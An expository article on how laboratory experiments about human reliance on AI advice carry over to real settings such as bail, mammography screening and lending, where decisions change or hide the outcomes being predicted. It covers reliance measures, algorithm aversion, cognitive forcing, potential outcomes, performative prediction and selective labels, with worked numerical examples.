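# When laboratory findings on AI advice carry over to systems whose decisions change the outcomes

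## How AI advice is studied in the laboratory

AI advice is a model's prediction or recommendation that a person sees before making the final decision. Judges in many American courts receive a risk score before deciding whether to release or detain a defendant, doctors read a suggested diagnosis, and workers on child maltreatment hotlines see an estimate of the danger to the child. The person can follow the advice or disregard it, so the system's results depend on how people use the advice as well as how often the model is right.

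Researchers in psychology, economics and human-computer interaction have run several hundred experiments on how people use AI advice. In most of them, participants judge cases with advice from a model, and the experimenter compares their judgments with answers already known. This design works best when no decision can change the answer, as with the number of calories in a meal. Many working systems, however, inform decisions that can change the outcome being predicted. A judge who detains a defendant may prevent the offence that a risk score predicted, and either way nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed it if released. How well laboratory findings carry over to courts, clinics and welfare offices depends in good part on this difference.

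### A typical trial

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, recruited 377 American adults online for a task of the usual form. (A DGP is a data-generating process, here the hidden workings of the AI.) Each participant saw 160 photographs of faces, one per round, and moved a slider to state the probability that the person was over 21 when the picture was taken. A message from an "AI Assistant" then said either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could move the slider again before submitting a final answer. At the end, a random draw picked one of the participant's reports, and the closer it was to the truth, the better the chance of a $6 bonus.

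If a report above 50% counts as a guess of "over 21", participants' first guesses were right 61.8% of the time and their final ones 66.2%. The AI alone was right 76.3% of the time. The advice helped, but the AI was still more accurate than 91% of the participants were with its advice. Half of the participants had read beforehand that the AI was right in about 76% of cases, while the other half knew nothing about it. The two halves did not differ significantly in final accuracy.

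The target variable is what the decision-maker wants to know, which in this task is whether the person was over 21. The experimenters score answers against a label, a recorded value that stands in for the target. Here the label is the age listed for the photograph in a public collection of face images, and it agrees with the target except where there are clerical errors.

### Counting reliance

Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measure reliance by observing people's behaviour rather than asking how much they trust the system. Over-reliance is usually defined as accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Ten invented trials from the age task show how each is counted.

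| Trial | Label | First guess | AI advice | Final answer | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over | Over | Over | Over | Right advice followed |
| 2 | Under | Over | Under | Under | Right advice followed |
| 3 | Over | Under | Over | Under | Under-reliance |
| 4 | Under | Under | Under | Under | Right advice followed |
| 5 | Over | Over | Under | Under | Over-reliance |
| 6 | Under | Under | Over | Under | Wrong advice rejected |
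| 7 | Over | Under | Under | Under | Over-reliance |
| 8 | Under | Over | Under | Under | Right advice followed |
| 9 | Over | Over | Over | Over | Right advice followed |
| 10 | Under | Over | Under | Over | Under-reliance |

The advice was wrong in three trials (5, 6 and 7), and the participant followed it in two of them, an over-reliance rate of 2/3. It was right in the other seven, and the participant rejected it in two of them, an under-reliance rate of 2/7. The participant's accuracy rose from five in ten before the advice to six in ten after it, while the AI alone was right in seven in ten. The final answer matched the advice in seven trials, but judging whether following the advice helped also requires knowing the correct answer for each trial.

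Trial 7 counts as over-reliance even though the participant was already wrong before the advice appeared and the advice changed nothing. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a stricter pair of measures that excludes such trials. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts out wrong and gets right advice adopts it. The participant did so in trials 2 and 8 but not in 3 and 10, which gives 50%. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts out right and gets wrong advice keeps their own answer. The participant did so in trial 6 but not in trial 5, which also gives 50%. The participant therefore gave in to wrong advice 67% of the time by the older measure and 50% of the time by the newer one. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 13 report over-reliance and 10 report relative AI reliance, so readers comparing figures across papers need to check which measure each paper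 uses.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports the stricter measures from an experiment with 46 physicians and a language model. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with the model. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. A supporting citation next to the model's answer made physicians more willing to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, raising the first rate from 34% to 77% and lowering the second from 92% to 35%.

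### The meal and the defendant

In one laboratory task, a participant looks at a photograph of a plate of food and names the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) chose this task in *To Trust or to Think* because lay people can do it, whereas judges and clinicians are hard and costly to recruit. The participant's answer does not change the amount of carbohydrate in any ingredient.

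In the second, a judge decides whether to release a defendant or keep them in jail before trial. The target variable is whether the defendant would reoffend if released, and the usual label is a recorded rearrest. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 80 papers with human participants and found that predicting reoffending was the most common task in the legal domain, which they attributed to the convenience of using public datasets of past defendants. Typically a participant reads a short profile and guesses whether the person was rearrested within two years. Green and Chen, in two of the surveyed papers, instead asked participants to estimate, in steps of ten percentage points, the likelihood that the defendant would commit a crime or miss a court date if released. All of these studies use archived cases, which are past cases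 with known labels that participants judge again, so the answers don't affect whether anyone is jailed.

Lai and colleagues warn against carrying results from one task to another without justification. They sort tasks by the stakes, the expertise required, how subjective the right answer is, and whether the AI imitates human judgement or finds patterns that people miss. They do not sort tasks by whether the decision can change the outcome, so predicting reoffending falls in the same class as guessing a stranger's income from census data. They also note that experts seldom take part. That had hardly changed five years later. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and seven of the 22 used a simulated AI instead of a working model.

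### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Statisticians write Y(1) for what would happen to a case under one decision and Y(0) for what would happen to the same case under the other. These are called potential outcomes. For the defendant, let 1 stand for release and 0 for detention, and let Y record whether an arrest for a new offence follows. A defendant who would be rearrested if released, and could not be if detained, has Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0. The difference, Y(1) − Y(0), is the effect of release on this defendant. The judge can make only one of the two decisions, so only one of the two values can be observed. For the meal, let Y be the grams of carbohydrate in the rice. If the rice contains 45 grams, then Y(1) = Y(0) = 45 whether or not the participant picks it, so one measurement gives both values.

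The same reasoning applies one step earlier, to the effect of advice on the person who receives it. Every participant has an answer A(1) that he or she would give with advice and an answer A(0) without it, and again the experimenter observes only one of them at a given moment. Random assignment gets around this. If a coin toss decides who sees the advice, the two groups are alike on average in skill, patience and everything else, and the difference between their average answers estimates the average effect of the advice:

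E[A | advice] − E[A | no advice] = E[A(1) − A(0)]

Assigning AI advice by coin toss lets an experiment measure how the advice changes participants' answers, which is the great strength of the laboratory. If participants chose for themselves whether to consult the AI, the less able might ask for it more often, and useful advice could then look harmful. When the cases come from archives, the coin toss gives no information about the effect of the decision on the outcome, Y(1) − Y(0), because the releases and detentions happened years earlier and nobody assigned them at random.

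### People abandon a model after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, to forecast how well the person had done relative to classmates. The applicants were real past students, so the school had admitted all of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Over 15 practice cases, one group saw a statistical model's forecasts next to the true results, another made its own forecasts and saw the true results, and a third did both. The fourth group had no practice. Each participant then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students would determine a bonus of up to $10.

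The model's forecasts correlated with the true results at 0.53, against 0.16 for the participants', and choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average instead of $1.38. But those who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it in all four studies that varied this experience, while seeing a human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

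The effect was weaker in a second task, ranking American states by their number of departing air passengers, where people made almost twice as much error as the model. In the larger of Dietvorst and colleagues' two studies with this task, some participants rated the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

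Later work finds less aversion on average, with considerable variation. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 people. They found a mild average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and say it is often an artifact of how researchers study it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people a generative AI tool for drawing diagrams that failed in one, three or five of ten demonstrations. Participants then bid to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so more errors did reduce use. A bidder who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the demonstrated rate would have valued it at 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids were therefore low even after one error, and additional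 errors lowered them less than they lowered the tool's expected value.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026) reports experiments that nearly reverse the findings of 2015. Participants relied heavily on language models from the first trial, at a rate of 83% in one experiment. Those who learned the true answer after each trial adjusted to how reliable the model was, but a consistently unhelpful model still persuaded them 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer. They did not make the same adjustment for human advisers, and they followed helpful humans less often than a language model of mixed quality. Without feedback, models changed the minds of unsure participants 89% of the time.

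The 2015 finding that visible errors reduce use has held up. The preference for human over machine advice has not held up as a general rule, and people's initial trust in the advice seems to have risen a great deal with language models. The effect of errors depends on people seeing them, and Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to use algorithms far more readily when they don't.

### Thinking before seeing the advice reduces over-reliance

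Buçinca and colleagues used the meal task to test what they call cognitive forcing, in which steps in the interface interrupt quick acceptance of the AI's advice and push a person to think the case through. The analysis covers 199 online participants. Each had to name the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right on 75% of the questions. When it was wrong, it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing one that was already low in them.

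Two of the designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately, and one of these also told participants when the AI was uncertain. Three forcing designs withheld the advice at first. One required participants to click to see it, one made them wait 30 seconds, and one had them give their own answer before seeing the advice and revising. When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time with the immediate designs and 48% with the forcing designs. Their share of correct answers on those questions was 8% and 27%, respectively. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing undid only part of the harm.

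The gain disappeared over all questions, with participants finding the right ingredient 56% of the time with immediate advice and 57% with forcing. Since the AI was right in three questions out of four, these averages imply that accuracy on the questions with right advice fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Forcing seems to have made people somewhat warier of all advice, including good advice. It also had less effect on the full answer, ingredient and substitute together, where over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. People tended to like and trust a design less the better they did with it on the questions where the AI was wrong.

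In the standard laboratory trial, people answer first and revise after seeing the advice, which is also one of the forcing designs. Raees and Papangelis count 20 of 22 experiments that ask for a first guess, because the stricter measures of reliance need one. If making a first guess reduces over-reliance, as the forcing designs did on average, most published figures will understate over-reliance on a tool that shows its score immediately.

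Attempts to repeat the benefit elsewhere have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric patients, a task closer to bail decisions than to the nutrition exercise. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. *Who Does What?* (2026), which examines the roles people give to language models in decisions, cites a test of forcing steps against language-model hallucinations and warns that such steps may make uncritical acceptance worse. Forcing is best treated as a promising design whose effect varies with the task, and the 16-point drop was measured in only one nutrition exercise with an invented AI.

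### Teams do worse than the better of the two alone

The third finding comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

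The average combines two opposite effects. The combination beat both people and the AI when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was ahead (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same interface for several tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the advice. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a human made the final decision, as judges and doctors do.

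In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI only, using AI agents to find, screen and code the literature. Their October 2026 run covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, almost none of them from the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Results were better where human and AI handled different parts of the task, though the analysis cannot show that the division of labour was the cause. The shortfall is based on only the 171 effect sizes that come with a score for the AI working alone, and the experiments that supplied them may differ from the rest.

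## Outcomes that a decision can change and outcomes it cannot

The experiments described so far score people's answers against records that the answers cannot change. A court or clinic that wants to learn from those scores has to know whether its own decisions can change the outcome. Economists illustrate the distinction with carrying an umbrella, which does not affect whether it rains, and performing a rain dance, which is meant to cause rain.

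### The umbrella and the rain dance

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) describes two hypothetical decisions about rain. A commuter sees clouds and has to decide whether to take an umbrella to work, which depends on how likely rain is. An official facing a drought has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which depends on whether dancing causes rain, and that cannot be learned from a weather forecast.

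Let D be the decision, Y the outcome (here, rain) and π(D, Y) the payoff, meaning how well things turn out for the decision-maker given both. A small change in the decision changes the payoff by

dπ/dD = ∂π/∂D + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂D)

The term ∂π/∂D is the decision's effect on the payoff with the rain held fixed. For the umbrella, it is the benefit of dry clothes minus the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. Its size depends on Y, so the commuter has to predict Y to calculate it. Kleinberg and colleagues call it the prediction term. In the bracket, ∂Y/∂D is how much the decision changes the rain, and ∂π/∂Y is how much a change in the rain is worth. Their product is the causal term. Only the prediction term remains for the umbrella, which has no effect on rain (∂Y/∂D = 0), and only the causal term remains for the dance, which brings no benefit except through rain (∂π/∂D = 0).

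Suppose carrying an umbrella reduces comfort by 1 unit and getting soaked reduces it by 5. The umbrella gains 4 units if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't, so with a chance of rain p the expected gain is 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1. Carrying it is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. Now suppose rain is worth 100 units to the official and the dance has no drawbacks. The expected gain from dancing is 100 times the difference between the chance of rain with the dance and the chance without it. The official cannot estimate that difference from a 90% forecast.

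Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where the decision depends on a forecast of rain but does not affect the rain. Their example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans insured by Medicare. Recovery takes months, so the operation is wasted on a patient who dies soon afterwards. They trained a model on patients who had surgery in 2010 to predict death between one and twelve months later. About 4% of all the patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth whom the model rated riskiest. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself may have caused some of them, and the decision to operate would then have affected the outcome being predicted. The case therefore resembles the umbrella partly because the analysis was designed that way, on the assumption that surgery has little effect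 on survival after the first month.

They also list bail as a prediction problem, which seems to conflict with the formula because detaining a defendant can change whether an offence happens. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) retells the umbrella story in a way that resolves this. In its version, prediction is enough when the decision-maker already knows how the decision affects the outcome. An umbrella certainly keeps its owner dry, so only the rain needs forecasting. Likewise, if detention certainly prevents new offences in the community, a judge needs to forecast only what the defendant would do if released. But unlike a commuter, who sees whether it rained even when carrying an umbrella, a judge who detains a defendant never sees whether release would have led to an offence.

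### Definitions

A decision-independent target stays the same whatever anyone decides. In potential-outcomes notation, Y(1) = Y(0) for every case. A target is decision-dependent if the decision informed by the advice can change it, so that Y(1) differs from Y(0) for at least some cases. It is also decision-dependent if its value is recorded after some decisions but not others, even if the decision doesn't change the value itself.

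The following identity explains why the difference matters for data. If D is 1 or 0, the outcome that actually occurs is

Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0)

When Y(1) = Y(0), the outcome Y does not depend on the decision D. If somebody also records Y in every case, the record is the same regardless of who decided what, or why. When Y(1) and Y(0) differ, each recorded outcome depends partly on the decision-maker's choice.

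### One arrow in a causal diagram

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) builds the distinction into a causal diagram, in which each node is a quantity and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The diagram has five main nodes. Y* is the target, with the star marking a quantity that the data do not contain directly, and Y is the label.

| Node | Meaning | Naming the ingredient with most carbohydrate | Deciding bail |
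|---|---|---|---|
| X | Information the model receives | Photograph of the plate | Age and criminal record |
| Z | Information only the human has | Little or none | What the defendant says in court |
| D | The decision, combining human judgement and model output | The ingredient named | Release or detention |
| Y* | Target | Actual carbohydrate content | Whether the defendant would reoffend if released |
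| Y | Label | Listed carbohydrate content | Recorded rearrest |

Arrows run from X to both the human and the model, and from Z to the human alone. Another link, called the measurement model, joins the target to the label. The lines between information and outcomes have no fixed direction because which one causes the other varies by field. For example, a student's poor attendance may contribute to a later failure, while a patient's existing disease produces the abnormal test result that a doctor reads.

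The remaining arrow runs from the decision to the target and the label. A task is decision-dependent if this arrow is present and decision-independent if it is absent. The decision can affect the target and the label differently. In an example from Guerdan and colleagues, enrolling a patient in a treatment programme improves the patient's health (the target) but raises the cost of care, which a health system may use as its label for poor health.

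Five sources of error can separate what a model learns from what the decision-maker wants to know. Guerdan and colleagues hold that one of them, outcome measurement error, can arise whether or not the decision can change the outcome. This error is a systematic gap between label and target. For example, a food database may list the wrong figure, and police may never hear of a crime. Human ratings of an online comment's toxicity can also contain this error, because different raters would have given the comment different scores, even though no later decision changes the score it received.

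On their account, the other four errors arise only when the decision can affect the outcome. Intervention effects arise because detention or treatment changes the outcome. Selective labels arise because a court can observe rearrest only among people it released. Selection bias arises when judges released some kinds of defendants more often than others, so the recorded cases differ from those the system will face. Confounding arises when something missing from the model's data, such as a defendant's conduct in court, influenced both the judge's decision and what happened later.

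The diagram also shows why the human's private information can be both useful and a source of error. In a decision-independent task, a human who knows something the model doesn't has a chance to correct the model. Where there is an arrow from decision to outcome, earlier decision-makers used the same kind of information to make the decisions behind the training data, so that information may already have distorted what the model learned.

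The claim needs to be qualified for selection bias, and Guerdan and colleagues partly do so by noting that non-random data collection can cause problems in any setting. A calorie model trained on restaurant meals may do badly on home cooking, even though no decision changes the calories in either. The missing arrow rules out only selection by past decisions that also affected the outcome or determined whether anyone recorded it.

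### House prices

Whether a decision can change the sale price of a house depends on the setting. In an experiment by Holstein and colleagues, participants predicted what houses had sold for from eight facts about each, such as the year of construction and the number of bathrooms. The model was given only five of these facts. The prices were already in the archive, and Guerdan and colleagues class the task as decision-independent. They add that published estimates might affect prices in other settings, and give the example of the Zestimate, which the American property site Zillow shows for individual homes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) states without hedging that Zillow's predictions affect sale prices.

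Suppose a house would sell for $400,000 without a published estimate, and each dollar by which a published estimate exceeds that amount raises the sale price by 20 cents. An estimate of $500,000 would then raise the price to $420,000. Buyers' trust in the estimate makes it look more accurate, because it is $80,000 above the sale price but $100,000 above what the house would otherwise have sold for.

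A prediction shown on a website can therefore change a quantity that it would not change in an experiment, depending on who sees the prediction and can act on it. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this idea to the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who in 1954 contrasted private predictions, which do not affect events, with public predictions, which can affect them. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern had argued that influential economic forecasts must change the economy in ways that make them wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such forecasts can still be correct. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the prediction ŷ. If outcomes lie within a fixed range and R has no sudden jumps, at least one prediction satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ) and comes true after publication. For the invented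 house, that prediction is $400,000.

### Tumours

In breast cancer screening, a radiologist's decision can affect the label but not the target. The target is whether a tumour is present when the mammogram is taken. The label depends on confirmation by biopsy or surgery, which normally follows only if the radiologist recalls the woman for further tests.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images if the score was raised. Two radiologists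 read roughly the riskiest tenth of examinations, and one radiologist read each of the rest. Radiologists made every recall decision, and they could recall a woman because of symptoms she had reported, which are not available to a model that reads only images.

The researchers relied on pathology reports for cancers found at screening. About 98% of the women were never recalled, so they had no such report. To learn about missed tumours, the researchers waited for interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds or within two years of a woman's last round. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the raw counts.

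| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All recorded cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women versus 1.76). The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial shows that AI support was not worse by more than the trial's 20% margin, but not whether it was better.

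Waiting is an imperfect substitute for the missing biopsies. A tumour that was present at the screening but caused no symptoms during the follow-up is recorded as no tumour, and one that began to grow after the screening is recorded as a miss. ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted only 20–30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram.

The first problem is probably substantial. Random assignment should have put about the same number of tumours in each group, but the table shows 7.9 recorded cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.7 in the standard group. If recording had been equally complete in both, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. The most likely explanation is that screening with AI found tumours of a kind that standard reading missed and that were not diagnosed within the next two years. If the standard group really had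 the same rate of cancer as the AI group, its radiologists found about 63% of the tumours, well below the published 73.8%. The published figure for the AI group is probably too high as well, because screening and follow-up will have missed some tumours there too.

Some of the additional tumours might never have harmed anyone, a problem known as overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues found that most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, with no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, interprets this pattern as a sign of real clinical benefit. The additional tumours were present whether or not they would have caused harm, and standard reading left similar tumours unrecorded.

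Guerdan and colleagues draw an arrow from the decision to both the target and the label, but in screening the decision to recall a woman affects only the label. That effect is enough to produce selective labels. It also allows confounding, because a woman's reported symptoms make both a recall and a tumour more likely. A hospital that asked only whether its decisions change the disease would wrongly conclude that it was safe from these errors.

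### Asking about one decision at a time

Grunberg and Modigliani's argument that a prediction can stay accurate after people react to it fails for many yes-or-no decisions, because the outcome changes abruptly when the prediction crosses the decision threshold. For example, a defendant might have a 70% chance of rearrest if released, and the judge might detain anyone with a predicted risk above 50%. If the model predicts a risk above 50%, the judge detains the defendant and the risk of rearrest falls to zero. If it predicts 50% or less, the judge releases the defendant and the risk is 70%. No prediction can therefore match the risk that results from it.

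The usual solution is to predict the outcome under one specified decision. The risk of rearrest *if released*, for example, is 70% whatever the judge decides. Guerdan and colleagues describe two common forms of this prediction. A lender or a court grants an opportunity and wants to know what would happen if it granted it, which is Y(1), where 1 stands for the loan or the release. A school or a child welfare agency offers help and wants to know what would happen without it, which is Y(0), where 0 stands for doing nothing. The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Pennsylvania, meant it to estimate the risk to the child before the county stepped in.

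Y(0), the outcome a family would have without an investigation, is fixed before the hotline worker decides. Investigating prevents anyone from observing Y(0) but does not change it. Redefining the target as Y(0) therefore turns a problem of dependence into one of missing data. The county knows Y(0) for the families it left alone but not for those it investigated. The target still counts as decision-dependent, because the decision determines whether its value is recorded, but statisticians have methods for handling missing data.

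The redefined outcome, Y(0), leaves out what the help would achieve. Raji and colleagues compare two rules for allocating help. The first selects people whose average outcome without help, E[Y(0) | X], exceeds some threshold, where "| X" means among people with the same recorded information. The second selects people for whom the average effect of help, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], is large enough. Many American homelessness services use a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which is meant to support the first rule. It rates how likely people are to become homeless again within two years without further housing support. The people at greatest risk need not be those whom housing support would help most. Raji and colleagues want organisations to choose between the rules openly instead of accepting whichever one is built into the software.

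Y(0) is also fixed only if each case's outcome does not depend on decisions made in other cases. Traffic does not meet this condition. A driver's travel time on the main road depends on how many other drivers received the same forecast, so the driver does not have one fixed travel time for that road that a forecast could predict.

### Past decisions and present decisions

Guerdan and colleagues define their two regimes in two ways. In the main text, a task is decision-dependent when the decision that the model informs also affects the outcome. In an appendix that classifies earlier experiments, they go by how the model's training data arose. The two definitions agree for a working court, because judges made the past decisions and will make the next ones, but they differ in a laboratory.

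Guerdan and colleagues, for example, class the admissions task of Dietvorst and colleagues as decision-dependent because the school had results only for students it had enrolled. They class Green and Chen's experiments on rearrest and loan default the same way, since rearrests were recorded only for defendants whom courts had released, and defaults only for applicants whom lenders had approved. Past decisions had determined which outcomes were in the data, but the participants' own decisions did not affect those outcomes.

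| | Present decision cannot change the outcome | Present decision can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Past decisions did not shape the records** | Naming the ingredient with most carbohydrate | Choosing pupils for a new tutoring scheme, with records from before any tutoring existed |
| **Past decisions shaped the records** | Judging archived defendants; forecasting past students' success | Setting bail with a risk score in a working court |

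The tutoring scheme shows how a model's forecasts can be misjudged even when its training data predate any tutoring. The school knows how every past pupil fared without tutoring, so it has Y(0) for all of them and can train a good model. Once tutoring starts, some pupils whom the model correctly marked as likely to fail will pass because of the tutoring, and anyone who compares forecasts with results will count these passes as errors.

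In the archived bail task, the record shows what released defendants did after release, so apart from measurement error it is the right standard for scoring participants' guesses about them. The record has no such outcomes for defendants whom judges detained, and they may well differ from those released. Measuring how much better guesses help in practice requires a live trial, such as one in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw risk scores for real defendants.

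Raji and colleagues separate the two problems in deployed systems. Past decisions may have hidden or altered the outcomes in an organisation's records, and future decisions may alter the outcomes that a new model is trying to predict. The distinction matters when following Guerdan and colleagues' advice to look for laboratory studies in the same regime as the system at hand. An archived rearrest task resembles a live bail hearing in its training data, because past decisions may have hidden or altered the recorded outcomes in both. But a decision made in the archived task cannot change the outcome, so in that respect the task is like the plate of food.

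### Performative prediction

Computer scientists study a related idea called performative prediction. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank judges a loan applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Standard machine learning theory assumes that a model faces a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed population with a distribution, 𝒟(θ), that depends on the model. Here θ is the model's settings, and 𝒟(θ) is the mix of people and outcomes once the model is in use.

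Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin, which can be restated in terms of loans. Suppose 70% of borrowers would repay if the bank used no model, and each percentage point of predicted repayment above 50% raises actual repayment by 0.2 points because the bank offers better terms. A model trained on the old data predicts 70%, and 74% then repay. Retrained on the new data, it predicts 74%, and 74.8% repay. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 75%, where it matches the outcome. They call such a model performatively stable.

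An exaggerated forecast can have a smaller error than the stable model. Predicting about 83% brings actual repayment to about 77% and lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. The error falls because the higher forecast pushes borrowers closer to certain repayment, and nearly certain outcomes are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, in contrast to learning, which improves predictions for the population as it stands. Here steering happens to help borrowers, but for a group that starts with 30% repaying, the error is smaller when the forecast is too pessimistic, which pushes repayment down.

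Performative prediction concerns the effect of a whole model on a whole population, while decision-dependence concerns one case and the decision about it. The effect on a population includes changes in the inputs, as when people rearrange their finances to earn a better credit score. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues also deals with what happens after a model is deployed, so it does not single out outcomes that went unrecorded because of an earlier decision, such as a tumour that a radiologist overlooked.

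*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) defines a narrower version of performativity that is much closer to AI advice. It holds the population's characteristics fixed and lets the chance of each person's outcome depend on the decision about them and their characteristics. Its example is an early warning system that predicts which pupils will fail to graduate. A warning may change whether a pupil graduates, but not the pupil's past test scores. The paper uses one symbol, ŷ, for the prediction or the decision, whereas with AI advice a person receives the prediction and then makes the decision. A teacher may ignore a model's prediction that a pupil will fail to graduate. An account of reliance therefore needs a separate term for the human decision, which the diagram of Guerdan and colleagues includes.

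Some predictions about people cannot change the outcome they predict. For example, guessing whether the person in a photograph was over 21 cannot change that person's age. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, therefore describes performative predictions too broadly when it says they occur whenever a prediction concerns people.

### Diagnosis and prognosis

Medicine distinguishes diagnosis, which identifies a condition that a patient already has, from prognosis, which forecasts what will happen to the patient. Diagnoses can seem decision-independent and prognoses decision-dependent, because treatment can change what happens to a patient later but not which condition the patient has now. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) describes how prognostic models can harm patients when doctors base treatment on them.

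Timing is nevertheless a poor guide to what a decision can affect. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change tomorrow's rain, whereas the label recorded for a tumour that already exists depends on whether the patient gets a biopsy. A single mammogram can also raise both a diagnostic and a prognostic question. The radiologist's decision can't change whether the woman has cancer today, only whether it is discovered, but recalling her may change whether she is alive in ten years by leading to earlier treatment.

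## Missing outcomes and information only the human had

A court has rearrest records only for the defendants whom earlier judges released. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) adds that the recorded cases are not a random sample. How much this harms the evaluation depends mainly on whether the earlier judges acted on information missing from the records.

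### A thousand identical defendants

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records, so a model cannot distinguish between them. Half of them show a warning sign in court, such as muttering a threat to a witness, that the judge notices but nobody records. If the court released everyone, police would rearrest 60% of the defendants with the sign and 20% of the others, or 40% overall. Taking the sign into account, the judge releases 10% of the defendants who show it and 90% of those who don't.

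| | With the sign | Without the sign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Rearrests if the court released everyone | 300 | 100 | 400 (40%) |
| Released by the judge | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Rearrests among those released | 30 | 90 | 120 (24%) |
| Detained by the judge | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Rearrests if the court had released them too | 270 | 10 | 280 (56%) |

A model trained on the 500 released defendants learns a rate of 120 in 500, and so gives every new defendant with this record a 24% risk. The true risk is 40%:

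overall risk = share released × risk if released + share detained × risk if released

40% = 0.5 × 24% + 0.5 × 56%

In each product, the risk is that of the group just named. The court's records supply every number on the right except the 56%.

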